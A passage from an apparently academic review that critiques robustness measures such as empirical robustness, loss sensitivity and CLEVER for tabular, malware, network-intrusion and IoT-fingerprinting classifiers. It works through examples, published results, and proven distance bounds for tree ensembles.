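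Some evidence suggests that unconstrained examples are also useful for training. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) reports that adversarial training on them was enough to defend against constrained ones. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, found that such training worked for botnet detection but brought little or no benefit for text and malware. For malware, the unrealistic attacks moved inputs in different directions from the realistic ones, and less far. An unconstrained distance is probably most informative when both kinds of attack move inputs in the same direction, but an evaluator has to run a realistic attack to find out whether they do.

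### Which change of decision matters

In image classification, any wrong label usually counts as a successful attack. An attacker who wants to get past a detector only needs malicious inputs to be classified as benign. Averaging the minimal perturbation over a whole test set mixes these inputs with benign ones, whose distances measure how easily someone could cause a false alarm.

Averaging over benign and malicious inputs can hide a weaker detector. Suppose 90% of the test inputs are benign, with scores 5 below the alarm threshold, and 10% are malicious, with scores 0.1 above it. If one unit of distance changes the score by one unit, the mean distance to the boundary is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 4.51. Raising the threshold by 0.05 increases the mean to 4.55 because the benign inputs are now further from the boundary. But the malicious inputs are now only 0.05 away, so an attacker needs a perturbation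 only half as large to evade detection.

Class imbalance can be much greater than in this example. In the botnet dataset in *TabularBench*, one class makes up 99.3% of the data. Simonetto and colleagues therefore specify which output the attacker wants to change in each dataset, such as a malicious connection or a rejected loan application. *TabAttackBench* uses only untargeted attacks, so its averages can include changes from either class to the other.

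Pierazzi and colleagues attacked only malware that the detector had caught, because malware that already passes needs no changes. This is sensible, but it makes detectors harder to compare, because their average distances would cover different sets of apps. Of 5,952 malicious test apps, the standard detector caught 5,330 and Sec-SVM caught 4,108. A detector could even improve its average by missing the malware nearest to its boundary, since the average would then exclude those apps.

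### Tree ensembles have no useful gradient

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether there are more than 10 packets, and gives the same score to every input that reaches the same final branch. Ensembles such as random forests and XGBoost combine many trees. Simonetto and colleagues note that these models often outperform neural networks on tabular data, so a measure that cannot handle them leaves out some of the most important models.

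The score of an ordinary tree ensemble is constant between the trees' split thresholds and jumps at them, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. For example, a detector's score might be 2 above the alarm threshold for flows with more than 10 packets and 2 below it for all others. A flow with 11 packets would pass if it had one packet fewer, but the loss gradient there is zero, so LLS rates the detector as perfectly smooth. CLEVER estimates a Lipschitz constant of zero and returns the radius of its ball, as it does for Goodfellow's staircase. Ordinary tree ensembles cause this failure without any special construction, because their scores are always step functions.

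Estimating the slope from two nearby outputs doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the step size the evaluator chooses. Comparing 11 packets with 10.9 gives a slope of 0, while comparing 11 with 10 gives a slope of 4. A 2024 study by He and colleagues left out tree models because its attacks needed gradients. Evaluators can still compute ER for tree models with attacks that need only the model's outputs.

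Smoothness may also be the wrong property to measure in such data. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) conclude from tests on Android malware that robustness in discrete spaces depends mainly on "feature alignment rather than decision-boundary smoothness", where alignment is the match between a program's logic and the features that represent it. If this holds more widely, even an exact LLS would not measure the main cause of robustness in these detectors.

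### CLEVER samples impossible records

CLEVER has a further problem with neural networks on tabular data. A random point from the ball it samples has zero probability of having a yes/no feature at exactly 0 or 1, or of satisfying a rule that two features must sum to a fixed value. If the data have even one such feature or rule, a full CLEVER run computes practically all of its 512,000 gradients at records that cannot exist.

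A steep region among invalid records lowers the CLEVER score even if no valid input falls in it. The apparent remedy, sampling only valid records, can break the proof behind the bound, which relies on the straight line between the original input and the altered one. Valid images form a box, so a line between two of them stays inside it, but a line between the two values of a yes/no feature passes through fractions, which are not valid values.

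For example, let a margin be cos(πu), where u is a yes/no feature coded as 0 or 1. The margin is 1 at u = 0 and −1 at u = 1, so flipping the feature changes the decision. The slope is zero at both values, so CLEVER restricted to them would estimate a Lipschitz constant of zero and return its sampling radius, however large. Including the values between 0 and 1 gives the correct constant, π, and a safe distance of 1/π ≈ 0.32. This is a valid lower bound, but the smallest feasible change is 1, about three times as large.

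### Text

Text can't be changed gradually the way an image can, because there is nothing halfway between two words. Language models represent words or parts of words as vectors, so an evaluator can compute gradients and distances between those vectors. But most points between them correspond to no word, and the distances depend on how the model represents words. For example, doubling the vectors and halving the weights of the next layer doubles every absolute distance without changing the model's output.

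Dyrmishi and colleagues used TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms. To compare attacks on text, they measured distances between sentence representations in the model's last hidden layer, so the result depends on the model. Counting changed words avoids that dependence but ignores meaning. Replacing "good" with either "great" or "bad" changes one word, but only "bad" is likely to change the correct label of a film review.

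### The 2024 study of imperceptibility

He et al. tested how well attacks designed for images produce unnoticeable changes in tabular data. They trained logistic regression, a linear support vector classifier (LinearSVC) and a small neural network on each of five datasets: Adult (income), German (credit), COMPAS (criminal reoffending), Diabetes and Breast Cancer. They ran FGSM and PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, and DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack without a budget. On the two purely numerical datasets, they also ran LowProFool, a version of DeepFool for tables that weights its changes toward less important features.

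They measured distance, the number of changed features, deviation from the data distribution, and *sensitivity*, the sum of the numerical changes after each is divided by its feature's standard deviation. They also examined individual examples for fixed features, unrealistic values and broken relations between features.

These are the averages for logistic regression on the German credit data:

| Attack | L2 distance | L-infinity distance | Sensitivity |
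|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.584 | 0.300 | 1.117 |
| PGD | 0.584 | 0.300 | 1.117 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.623 | 0.415 | 1.067 |
| DeepFool | 0.644 | 0.336 | 0.977 |

FGSM and PGD made the smallest changes in L2 and DeepFool the largest, but the order reverses when the changes are measured by sensitivity. The two measures differ in more than scaling, since sensitivity adds up absolute changes and leaves out categorical features. Still, even the ranking of attacks depends on how an evaluator defines a small change.

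The attacks also changed almost every numerical feature, on average at least 7.4 of the 8 in the Diabetes data and 29.8 of the 30 in the Breast Cancer data. These figures exclude the Carlini-Wagner attack on LinearSVC, which rarely succeeded. Such widespread changes would be normal for an image, but someone reading a patient's record could notice that so many entries had changed.

DeepFool also changed features that should stay fixed. Against the neural network on the Adult data, it changed race in 648 of 6,513 examples, sex in 345 and marital status in 1,096. The other attacks changed none of these, but He and colleagues don't take this as evidence that those attacks respect fixed features. FGSM and PGD, for instance, cannot move a one-hot column from 0 to 1 with a budget of 0.3.

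The altered records were often absurd. In one COMPAS example, DeepFool changed a man's age from 80 to 18, his prior offences from 0 to 38 and his race from Caucasian to Native American, but left his age group at "Greater than 45". In a Diabetes example, the Carlini-Wagner attack raised the body mass index from 29.7 to 46.0, DeepFool raised it to 59.9, and LowProFool, which was designed for tabular data, raised it to 67.1.

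Whether such changes need to be unnoticeable depends on the application. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) cites work with a bank where human operators could catch suspicious inputs, whereas Grini and colleagues consider human perception irrelevant to network traffic. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* kept the L2 norm because nobody had tested the proposed alternatives against human judgement or compared them with each other. The measures of He and colleagues are also untested against human judgement, since their study had no human participants.

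He and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between effectiveness and imperceptibility, but their success rates make this doubtful. The figures for LinearSVC show the problem:

| Dataset | Model accuracy | DeepFool success | Carlini-Wagner success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.35% | 85.32% | 14.76% |
| German | 80.50% | 81.25% | 18.23% |
| COMPAS | 79.97% | 79.76% | 20.81% |
| Diabetes | 76.62% | 75.78% | 25.78% |
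| Breast Cancer | 97.37% | 98.44% | 4.69% |

DeepFool's success rate is close to the model's accuracy on every dataset, and the Carlini-Wagner attack's is close to the model's error rate. He and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the final prediction differs from the true label. With two classes, an attack that flips every prediction succeeds only on the inputs the model originally classified correctly, so its success rate equals the accuracy. If an attack flips nothing, only the model's original mistakes count as successes, so its success rate equals the error rate. DeepFool therefore probably flipped nearly every prediction, and the Carlini-Wagner attack almost none.

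The main evidence for the trade-off is that successful examples had larger distances than unsuccessful ones, but this pattern could arise without a trade-off. DeepFool's "failures" were probably inputs that the model had misclassified and DeepFool had corrected. Such inputs often lie near the model's boundary, where a small change is enough to correct them. Many of the Carlini-Wagner attack's failures may be inputs that it hardly changed. He and colleagues excluded the Carlini-Wagner results on LinearSVC from their comparison because the success rates were so low, but they used the same definition of success for the other results.

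## What studies of detectors reported with these measures, 2022 to 2026

Published work that uses ER, LLS or CLEVER on non-image data includes a study that identifies devices by their hardware timings, a network intrusion study and two frameworks that score a model's trustworthiness. The device study is the most useful because it reports all three measures for the same four models, along with how often attacks on them succeeded.

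### Telling 45 Raspberry Pis apart

*Adversarial attacks and defenses on ML- and hardware-based IoT device fingerprinting* describes a neural network that recognises individual Raspberry Pi computers by small differences in how fast their components work, to stop an unauthorised device from passing as a legitimate one. The researchers collected data over 100 days from 45 Pis with identical software, including how many cycles the graphics processor completes while the main processor sleeps for a fixed time. Each input joins ten records of 215 values, or 2,150 in total. The network combines recurrent and convolutional layers. Its accuracy was 96% overall and 80% on the device that was hardest to recognise.

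Different Pi models run at different speeds, so the researchers used quantile scaling, which replaces each value with its rank among all values of that feature. If the scaled values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.05 means moving past 5% of the readings, however many milliseconds that takes. A distance in these units therefore gives little idea of how much a timing has changed. Suppose half of the readings for one feature lie between 10.0 and 10.1 milliseconds, and the slowest 1% lie between 11 and 20. A change of 0.1 milliseconds across the first range counts as 0.5, while a change of 9 milliseconds across the second counts as 0.01.

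The researchers then tested whether altered measurements from one Pi could pass as those of another. They assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the model, used the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and tuned each attack for the highest success rate. An attack succeeded only if the model named the chosen target device. They repeated the tests on three defended models. One used defensive distillation, one used adversarial training on FGSM, BIM and PGD examples, and one combined the two:

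| Attack and budget | Original | Distilled | Adversarially trained | Both defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 0.05 | 30.6% | 27.3% | 27.0% | 15.6% |
| BIM, 0.5 | 88.2% | 30.2% | 14.8% | 16.3% |
| MIM, 0.05 | 85.4% | 79.5% | 19.2% | 17.8% |
| PGD, 0.6 | 88.2% | 27.4% | 11.6% | 12.4% |
| NewtonFool | 9.9% | 6.0% | 8.5% | 8.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 17.7% | 11.9% | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | 8.3% | 8.4% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
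| Boundary | 25.1% | 9.9% | 8.9% | 8.6% |

BIM repeats FGSM in small steps, and MIM adds momentum to BIM to make it less likely to get stuck in a local optimum. NewtonFool, a gradient attack, replaced DeepFool, which cannot target a chosen class. The Boundary attack uses only the model's outputs. The JSMA attack failed on every model.

In the paper's table, the combined defence had the lowest attack success rate for three of the eight attacks, and adversarial training alone had the lowest for another three. The paper, however, concludes that the combined defence was the most robust because its rates were the lowest for seven attacks. That count probably comes from comparing it only with the original model, which had a higher rate for seven attacks. The combined defence also had the lowest average rate, 12%, compared with 13% for adversarial training alone, 25% for distillation and 44% for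 the original model.

### Comparing the measures with the attacks

The researchers computed the three measures on the same four models. They used FGSM for ER, and a radius of 8 in L2 for CLEVER:

| Measure | More robust if | Original | Distilled | Adversarially trained | Both defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER, FGSM with budget 0.05 | Higher | 0.0616 | 0.0613 | 0.0648 | 0.0639 |
| Loss sensitivity | Lower | 5.14 | 4.79 | 6.84 | 6.78 |
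| Mean CLEVER, untargeted | Higher | 0.0056 | 0.0058 | 0.0045 | 0.0052 |
| Mean CLEVER, targeted | Higher | 0.0218 | 0.0239 | 0.0210 | 0.0240 |

No measure tracked the attack results well. Adversarial training reduced the average attack success rate by more than two thirds, but loss sensitivity worsened by 33% and untargeted CLEVER by 20%. Those two measures ranked the four models in the same order, with both adversarially trained models at the bottom. Targeted CLEVER was more comparable to the attacks, which were also targeted. It ranked the combined defence first by a tiny margin, but ranked adversarial training alone last, below the undefended model.

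The paper's introduction and results both describe the higher loss sensitivity as an improvement, but by the toolbox's definition it is a deterioration. The rise may reflect only lower confidence, so it doesn't show that adversarial training failed, but it isn't evidence that the training worked either.

ER came closest, because it ranks both adversarially trained models above the other two. But the gain is only about 5%, and it may have nothing to do with the decision boundary. If FGSM moved every value by the full 0.05, the size of the change was the same for every input and every model, and ER would depend only on the norms of the inputs that fooled each model. The rise from 0.0616 to 0.0648 would then mean that the inputs that fooled the second model had norms about 5% smaller, not that they were further from the boundary. Searching for the smallest budget that works on each input would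 avoid this problem, but the paper does not describe such a search. It also reports FGSM's success rate only for reaching the target device, whereas ER counts every change of label.

The CLEVER averages are hard to interpret because the scores vary so much between inputs. For the original model, the targeted scores have a mean of 0.0218 and a standard deviation of 0.0363. Since the researchers used the same test data for each model, counting how many inputs had higher scores and how many had lower ones would have been more informative than comparing averages. The paper also omits the number of batches and samples, so readers cannot judge the sampling error.

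The radius of 8 is also a concern, because nearly all of CLEVER's random samples lie about that far from the input. With 2,150 values per input, a point at that distance differs from the original by about 0.17 per value, more than three times the FGSM budget. The untargeted scores average 0.0056, about 1,400 times smaller than the radius, so CLEVER used gradients measured far from the input to estimate a very small safe distance.

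### Problems with the attack results

The success rates are not a reliable standard either. BIM had a budget of 0.5 per value and MIM had 0.05, so BIM was allowed every change that MIM was and should have been able to do at least as well. It did on the original model, but on the distilled model BIM succeeded on 30% of inputs and MIM on 80%. Distillation therefore seems to have disrupted BIM's search without moving the boundary very far, which would be consistent with its failure on images.

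Similarly, on the adversarially trained model, FGSM succeeded on 27% of inputs with a single step of 0.05, while PGD succeeded on 12% with many steps and a budget of 0.6. A well-tuned PGD attack should have done better, so the 12% probably understates the model's fragility. The Boundary attack, which needs no gradients, succeeded on 25% of inputs on the undefended model and 9% on the adversarially trained one. This is some evidence that adversarial training really helped, but the attack was weak even without it.

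The most successful attack on each model had a success rate of 88% against the original, 80% against distillation, 27% against adversarial training and 18% against the combination. Distillation therefore helped very little against the strongest attack, and its small gains in CLEVER and loss sensitivity look more consistent with these figures than with the average success rates. The low scores for adversarial training are still hard to explain if the metrics measure robustness.

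The researchers ran the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, which looks for the smallest change, on the original model for almost 18 hours, but did not report the distances it found. They considered distance irrelevant when no person looks at the measurements. That is a sensible reason not to require unnoticeable changes, but ER and CLEVER are themselves distances, so the attack's distances would have shown directly whether the CLEVER scores were plausible as lower bounds. The low success rate would still have needed an explanation, since this attack has no fixed limit on the size of the change.

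The paper does not examine whether a real Pi could produce the altered timings. Its temperature experiment comes closer to testing a feasible change. The researchers sorted each device's data by temperature, trained a model on one end of the range and tested it on the other. Accuracy was 96% or 94%, depending on the direction, compared with 96% for the ordinary split. The recognition rate for the device that was hardest to recognize fell from 80% to 64% in one direction and 67% in the other. None of the three measures was designed to predict failures in which all the features shift together for a physical reason.

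### A CLEVER score that does not use the model

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compared three intrusion detectors on ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of 1.23 million network flows from connected devices. Each flow has 30 features and belongs to one of 12 classes, such as benign traffic, port scans and floods. The detectors were a random forest, a recurrent network (LSTM) and a network that the paper calls convolutional (CNN) but describes as having six fully connected layers.

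The paper introduces CLEVER as an estimate of the minimal perturbation based on extreme value theory, but the formula it uses is

CLEVER_c = (1 / N(N − 1)) Σ_{i≠j} ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖₂,

where x₁ to x_N are 100 flows from class c. This is the average distance between two flows of the same class. The calculation involves no logits, no gradients and no sampling around an input. In the algorithm that Nicolae and colleagues give for the real score, every step after the random sampling depends on the model.

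A quantity computed without the model can't measure the distance to the model's decision boundary. If a class has two flows, with values of 1 and 3 on a single feature, the average distance between them is 2, so the "CLEVER score" is 2 wherever the detector's threshold is. But the flows are 2.1 and 0.1 from the boundary if the threshold is 3.1, and 99 and 97 from it if the threshold is 100.

Raj and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that a class lies close to a boundary, but the formula contains no information about other classes. A flow's distance to the boundary is the gap between it and the nearest region with a different label. A compact class can be far from every other class, and a boundary can run through the middle of a widely spread one.

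The paper's second measure, "perturbability", doesn't add independent evidence. The introduction describes it as a distance between classes, but its formula, like the first measure's, averages the distance between flows of the same class. It uses all the test flows instead of 100 and counts each flow's zero distance to itself. For a large class, the two numbers should be nearly equal. The paper nevertheless treats high values of both as a sign of a robust class and says that disagreement between them needs careful interpretation. Such disagreement would mostly reflect which 100 flows were drawn. ARP spoofing has only one flow in the test set, so it has no pair to measure.

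The scores also depend on how the features are scaled. Raj and colleagues standardised the features, so the root-mean-square distance between two random flows is about √(2 × 30) ≈ 7.7. They report scores above 8.0 for brute-force attacks, which suggests that those flows are about as far apart as random pairs from the whole dataset. The features include a timestamp and a numeric code for the flow's identifier, so a class can get a higher score just because its traffic was recorded over a longer period.

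### Which conclusions depend on the score

One of the paper's three main findings is that reconnaissance attacks, such as ping sweeps and vulnerability scans, are vulnerable "across all architectures". In support, it cites CLEVER scores below 1.5 for these attacks, compared with more than 8.0 for brute force. But the scores were computed without the model, so they could not differ between architectures.

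The paper has separate evidence that classes differ. Under similar attacks, F1, which combines precision and recall, fell by up to 78% for reconnaissance and by only 0.04% for brute force. These losses do depend on the models, and they support the advice to consider each class separately. The paper doesn't establish whether the spread of a class predicts its vulnerability, because it gives only those two ranges of scores and no score for benign traffic, which lost the most F1 in the two neural networks. Testing the link would require the scores and the losses for all the classes.

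The comparison of detectors also stands apart from the score. These are the accuracies on the test set, where ε is the largest change to any standardised feature:

| Attack | CNN | LSTM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.05 | 56.1% | 58.3% | 26.6% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
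| PGD, ε = 0.05 | 45.3% | 49.0% | 26.6% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

Raj and colleagues call this the "False Champion Problem", because the most accurate detector without an attack was the least accurate under every attack. They recommend the CNN for production use, but it outperformed the LSTM only at the smallest budget, and the LSTM was slightly ahead in the other four tests. Three models are also too few to establish the general inverse relationship between accuracy and robustness that the paper claims.

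A random forest has no useful gradient, so the researchers tested it with adversarial examples they had made for the CNN. Using these examples does not explain away the forest's collapse, since an attack designed for the forest could have done even more damage. However, the forest's result measures a different quantity from the neural networks' results, because it reflects how well another model's examples transfer rather than the effect of a direct attack.

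At the smallest FGSM budget, the forest was probably labelling almost every flow benign, which would explain why larger budgets made no difference. Benign flows make up 26.9% of the test set, so a detector that labelled every flow benign would have an accuracy of 26.9% and a weighted F1 of 11.4%. The forest had an accuracy of 26.8% and a weighted F1 of 11.6%.

Scaling is one possible cause. The paper describes ε = 0.01 as 1% of the feature's range, but for standardised features it is 1% of a standard deviation. Suppose 99% of flows have at most 10 packets and 1% have 10,000. The standard deviation is then about 1,000 packets, so a change of 0.01 is about 10 packets, which covers the whole range of ordinary flows. Network features often have such extreme values. Adding random noise of the same size would show whether the forest fails only under adversarial changes or under almost any change.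 The researchers tested random noise and rated the forest unsuitable under such shifts, but the paper gives no accuracies.

These results don't show how the detectors would handle altered traffic on a real network, because the attacks can change every feature independently, including the timestamp and the protocol code. Raj and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the attacks "will still result in broken network packet samples". The forest does collapse in feature space, but the study doesn't show that any feasible change would cause the collapse.

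### Trust scores

CLEVER's early reputation in the literature on trustworthy AI was stronger than its evidence justified. In their first paper on CLEVER, Weng and colleagues listed "strong theoretical guarantees" among its advantages, although only the theorem provides a guarantee, not the sampled estimate. Three years after Goodfellow's counterexample, *A Survey on Trust Metrics for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2021) presented CLEVER as a way to approximate a formal guarantee of robustness.

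*A Framework Quantifying Trustworthiness of Supervised Machine and Deep Learning Models*, a 2023 workshop paper by Huertas Celdran, Kreischer and colleagues, combines all three measures. Their software gives a model trained on tabular data scores from 1 to 5 for fairness, explainability, robustness and accountability. It converts each measure into a score using preset thresholds, then takes weighted averages. Users can change the thresholds and weights, and the researchers admit that the defaults may be arbitrary.

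The robustness score combines different measures for different models:

| Model | Measures in the robustness score |
|---|---|
| Neural network | Confidence, loss sensitivity, CLEVER, and ER with three attacks |
| Logistic regression or support vector machine | Confidence, and ER with three attacks |
| Tree ensemble | Confidence, and a verifier's bound on the distance |

A score of 3 for a neural network is hardly comparable to a score of 3 for a tree ensemble. The verifier gives an absolute distance, whereas ER divides the distance by the size of the input. The score also directly includes confidence, as an average of precision-like values at different thresholds, although a confident model can be easy to attack.

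Averaging ER over FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool also gives a model a higher score when one of the attacks is weak. If the three attacks find changes of relative size 0.30, 0.10 and 0.12 for an input, the best estimate of the minimal perturbation is 0.10, but the average is 0.17.

The framework defines loss sensitivity as the L1 norm of the loss gradient, whereas the toolbox uses the L2 norm. The framework also describes smaller variation in the output as a sign of a smoother model, the opposite of how the device fingerprinting study treated the measure. All four researchers from that study also worked on the framework.

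Huertas Celdran and colleagues demonstrate the software on two support vector machines that detect attacks on Raspberry Pis used as radio sensors. The models use 74 or so counts of events in the operating system. One was trained on standardised data and the other on raw data:

| | Standardised data | Raw data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 87% |
| Robustness score | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Accountability score | 4.0 | 2.8 |
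| Overall trust score | 3.1 | 2.5 |

They conclude that the first model is more trustworthy, partly because it is more robust. The robustness scores can't establish that it is more robust, because ER depends on where the data are centred. The same FGSM budget is also a different relative size in each model's data. A shift of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation for the first model but may be a negligible fraction of an event count for the second. The paper gives neither the ER values nor the success rates behind the scores, so readers can't separate these effects from a real difference in robustness. Standardisation also raises the accountability score directly, so it may count twice in the overall score.

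In *FederatedTrust*, Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2023) extend the idea to federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. They tested their prototype on handwritten characters and on N-BaIoT, a network security dataset for connected devices. The prototype uses CLEVER as its measure of "certified robustness", converts it to a value between 0 and 1, and averages it with other scores. By default, CLEVER determines a third of the robustness score and one eighteenth of the overall score, so even a change from the worst possible value to the best would raise the overall score by only about 0.06. A serious weakness could therefore go unnoticed in the overall score.

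In *FederatedTrust*, "empirical robustness" refers to how well training withstands poisoning, in which a participant supplies corrupted data or model updates, rather than to the ER metric. The prototype leaves this measure out because there are too many possible attacks, and Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues suggest that certified robustness could help cover it. CLEVER is a poor substitute for the missing measure because it concerns changes to the inputs of a finished model. A model trained on deliberately swapped labels could misclassify most inputs and still get a high CLEVER score, because those inputs could lie far from its decision boundary.

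### What the studies report about their settings

Readers need to know the scaling, the CLEVER radius, the success rate of the attack and whether the altered inputs are feasible. The three comparisons of security models described in detail above vary in how much of this they provide:

| | Device identification | Intrusion detection | Support vector machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Quantiles | Standardised | One standardised, one raw |
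| CLEVER radius | 8 in L2 | None, because the formula has no radius | CLEVER does not apply |
| Attack success | Rate of reaching the target | Accuracy under attack | Not reported |
| Feasibility of altered inputs | Not tested | Not tested, and the authors expect broken packets | Not tested |

All three studies report the scaling, two report how well the attacks worked, one reports a radius and none tests feasibility. To recover a distance in real units, a reader needs more than the name of the scaling method. Standardised data also requires each feature's standard deviation, and quantile scaling requires the distribution of the original values. Without these, a reader of the device study cannot convert a CLEVER score of 0.0056 into microseconds, or judge whether the hardware's ordinary variation is larger than that.

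## Measures designed for constrained and discrete data, 2019 to 2026

### Proven distances for tree ensembles

LLS and CLEVER fail on tree ensembles because the score is flat between thresholds, but those flat regions make it possible to prove how far an input is from the boundary. A decision tree divides the input space into boxes, one for each leaf, or final branch, and gives every input in a box the same value. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses these boxes to compute lower bounds on the minimal perturbation in L-infinity.

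For a single tree, the minimal perturbation is the L-infinity distance from the input to the nearest box with a different label. The distance to a box is the largest amount by which any feature lies outside the box's range for that feature. Computing the minimal perturbation exactly takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

An ensemble adds up the values from all its trees, so the attacker needs a point that reaches the right combination of leaves. Earlier work had shown that finding the nearest such point is NP-complete. Take a detector with two features, a and b, which raises an alarm when the sum of two trees is positive:

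- Tree 1 gives −1 if a ≤ 0.4 and +2 otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives −1 if a > 0.6. For smaller a, it gives +2 if b > 0.2 and −1.5 if b ≤ 0.2.

At the input (0.5, 0.5), both trees give +2 and the sum is 4. These are all the combinations of leaves:

| Leaf of tree 1 | Leaf of tree 2 | Sum | L-infinity change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a > 0.4 | a ≤ 0.6, b > 0.2 | 4 | 0 |
| a > 0.4 | a ≤ 0.6, b ≤ 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
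| a > 0.4 | a > 0.6 | 1 | just over 0.1 |
| a ≤ 0.4 | a ≤ 0.6, b > 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| a ≤ 0.4 | a ≤ 0.6, b ≤ 0.2 | −2.5 | 0.3 |
| a ≤ 0.4 | a > 0.6 | −2 | impossible |

The true distance is 0.3, because the only possible combination with a negative sum requires lowering a to 0.4 and b to 0.2. A cruder method would add up the lowest value each tree could give within the permitted change. Once a can move by slightly more than 0.1, each tree could give −1, so this method guarantees only 0.1. It doesn't account for the fact that a can't be below 0.4 and above 0.6 at once.

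Chen and colleagues exclude such combinations with a graph. Each leaf within reach is a node, and a line joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. A possible combination has one leaf from each tree, with every pair joined, which graph theory calls a clique. Checking pairs is enough even for hundreds of trees, because boxes with parallel sides always share a common point if every two of them overlap. (Three discs, by contrast, can overlap in pairs without a common point.)

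Listing every clique would take too long for a large ensemble, so the algorithm merges the trees in small groups. It lists the possible combinations within each group exactly, then adds up the groups' worst totals, as the crude method does for single trees. The result is still a valid lower bound, because the algorithm can only err by including combinations that can't occur. Merging the groups again tightens the bound, and a user can stop at any stage. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) describes this merging as its main contribution. Each run determines whether a change of a given size could flip the decision, and a ten-step binary search converts these results into a distance.

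These are averages for gradient-boosted trees with standard training, on features scaled to between 0 and 1:

| Dataset | Trees | Attack distance | Exact distance | Proven lower bound | Time, exact | Time, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diabetes | 20 | 0.064 | 0.049 | 0.042 | 0.061 s | 0.018 s |
| ijcnn1 | 60 | 0.047 | 0.030 | 0.026 | 4.64 s | 0.101 s |
| covtype | 80 | 0.058 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 355 s | 3.39 s |
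| webspam | 100 | 0.027 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 47.2 s | 0.404 s |
| HIGGS | 300 | 0.015 | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 68 min | 1.29 s |

The exact distances come from a mixed-integer programme, and for covtype and HIGGS they cover 50 inputs instead of 500. The lower bounds were between 66% and 87% of the exact distances. For the HIGGS ensemble, the largest of these, computing the bound was about 3,000 times faster than computing the exact distance.

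These attack distances show that ER can greatly overstate the robustness of tree ensembles. On webspam, the attack's average distance was 0.027, about 35 times the exact distance. The attack also understated the improvement from training a model to resist attacks. When Chen and colleagues tested such a model on webspam, the exact distance was 20 times as large, at 0.015, and the proven lower bound was 22 times as large, but the attack distance less than doubled, to 0.048.

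The method accepts any box of permitted inputs, so it can also account for what an attacker is able to change. A fixed feature gets a range of zero, and a feature that can only increase gets a range that extends only upwards. In the two-tree example, no permitted change can silence the alarm if b is fixed or if both features can only increase. The ordinary distance is 0.3 in all these cases.

Chen and colleagues suggest moving one feature at a time to find those that can't change the decision on their own, which they call unimportant. In the example, changing a or b alone can't silence the alarm, so both would count as unimportant, yet changing them together by at most 0.3 each can silence it. Safe ranges for single features therefore don't guarantee a safe range for the whole input.

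Boxes cannot express rules that link features, such as the one for mean packet length, so the bound also covers some impossible records and may be too small. The bound still depends on how the features are scaled.

### Replacing the norm with the attacker's cost

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, propose measuring a change by what it costs the attacker, for example in dollars. Their example is a fraud detector that uses the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. Switching from an Android phone to an iPhone has a price, even though it is unclear whether it is a small change. Early research on evading classifiers used costs, but Kireev and colleagues note that the field largely replaced them with norms after the discovery of adversarial images.

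Their cost function must be zero when nothing changes and positive otherwise. It can handle both categorical and numerical features, and raising a feature's value can cost more than lowering it. To make the search practical, they assume the total cost is the sum of the costs of changing each feature.

Measuring distance by cost can change the minimal attack on the linear detector from the first section. Its score is 3a + 4b − 5, and at the point (3, 4) an attacker has to lower it by 20. Under L1, the smallest change that does this is lowering b by 5. Suppose a unit of a costs $1 and a unit of b costs $2. Each dollar then lowers the score by 3 if spent on a, but by 2 if spent on b. Ignoring any limits on the values, the cheapest attack lowers a by 20/3 for $6.67, compared with $10 for the change to b. Standardising the features would change every norm but not the price, so a cost-based distance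 avoids the scaling problem.

Costs can also reverse a robustness ranking. Suppose an attacker can evade fraud detector A by changing the email domain and the device type for $5 each, but can evade detector B only by changing the payment card type for $50. With one-hot codes, the L2 distance is 2 for A and 1.41 for B, so A looks more robust even though B costs five times as much to evade.

Kireev and colleagues also define the *utility* of an attack as the attacker's gain minus the cost, and assume that attackers go ahead only if the utility reaches some minimum. If a fraudulent transaction is worth $30, evading A is profitable and evading B is not, but if it is worth $2,000, both are profitable. The relevant budget therefore differs from input to input, which a single average distance can't show. In their experiments, defences that treated all inputs as equally valuable could make a model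 weaker against attackers who valued some inputs more than others. Defences designed around the gains worked well against both these attackers and those who valued all inputs equally.

Their attack changes one feature of a record at a time, keeping the record feasible. At each step it picks the change that most raises the model's score for the target class per dollar. It needs only the model's scores, so it works on tree ensembles. They tested it on logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees and TabNet, a neural network for tables, using data on Twitter bots, card transactions and home loans. For the card transactions, they let the attacker change only the card type, the email domain and the payment device.

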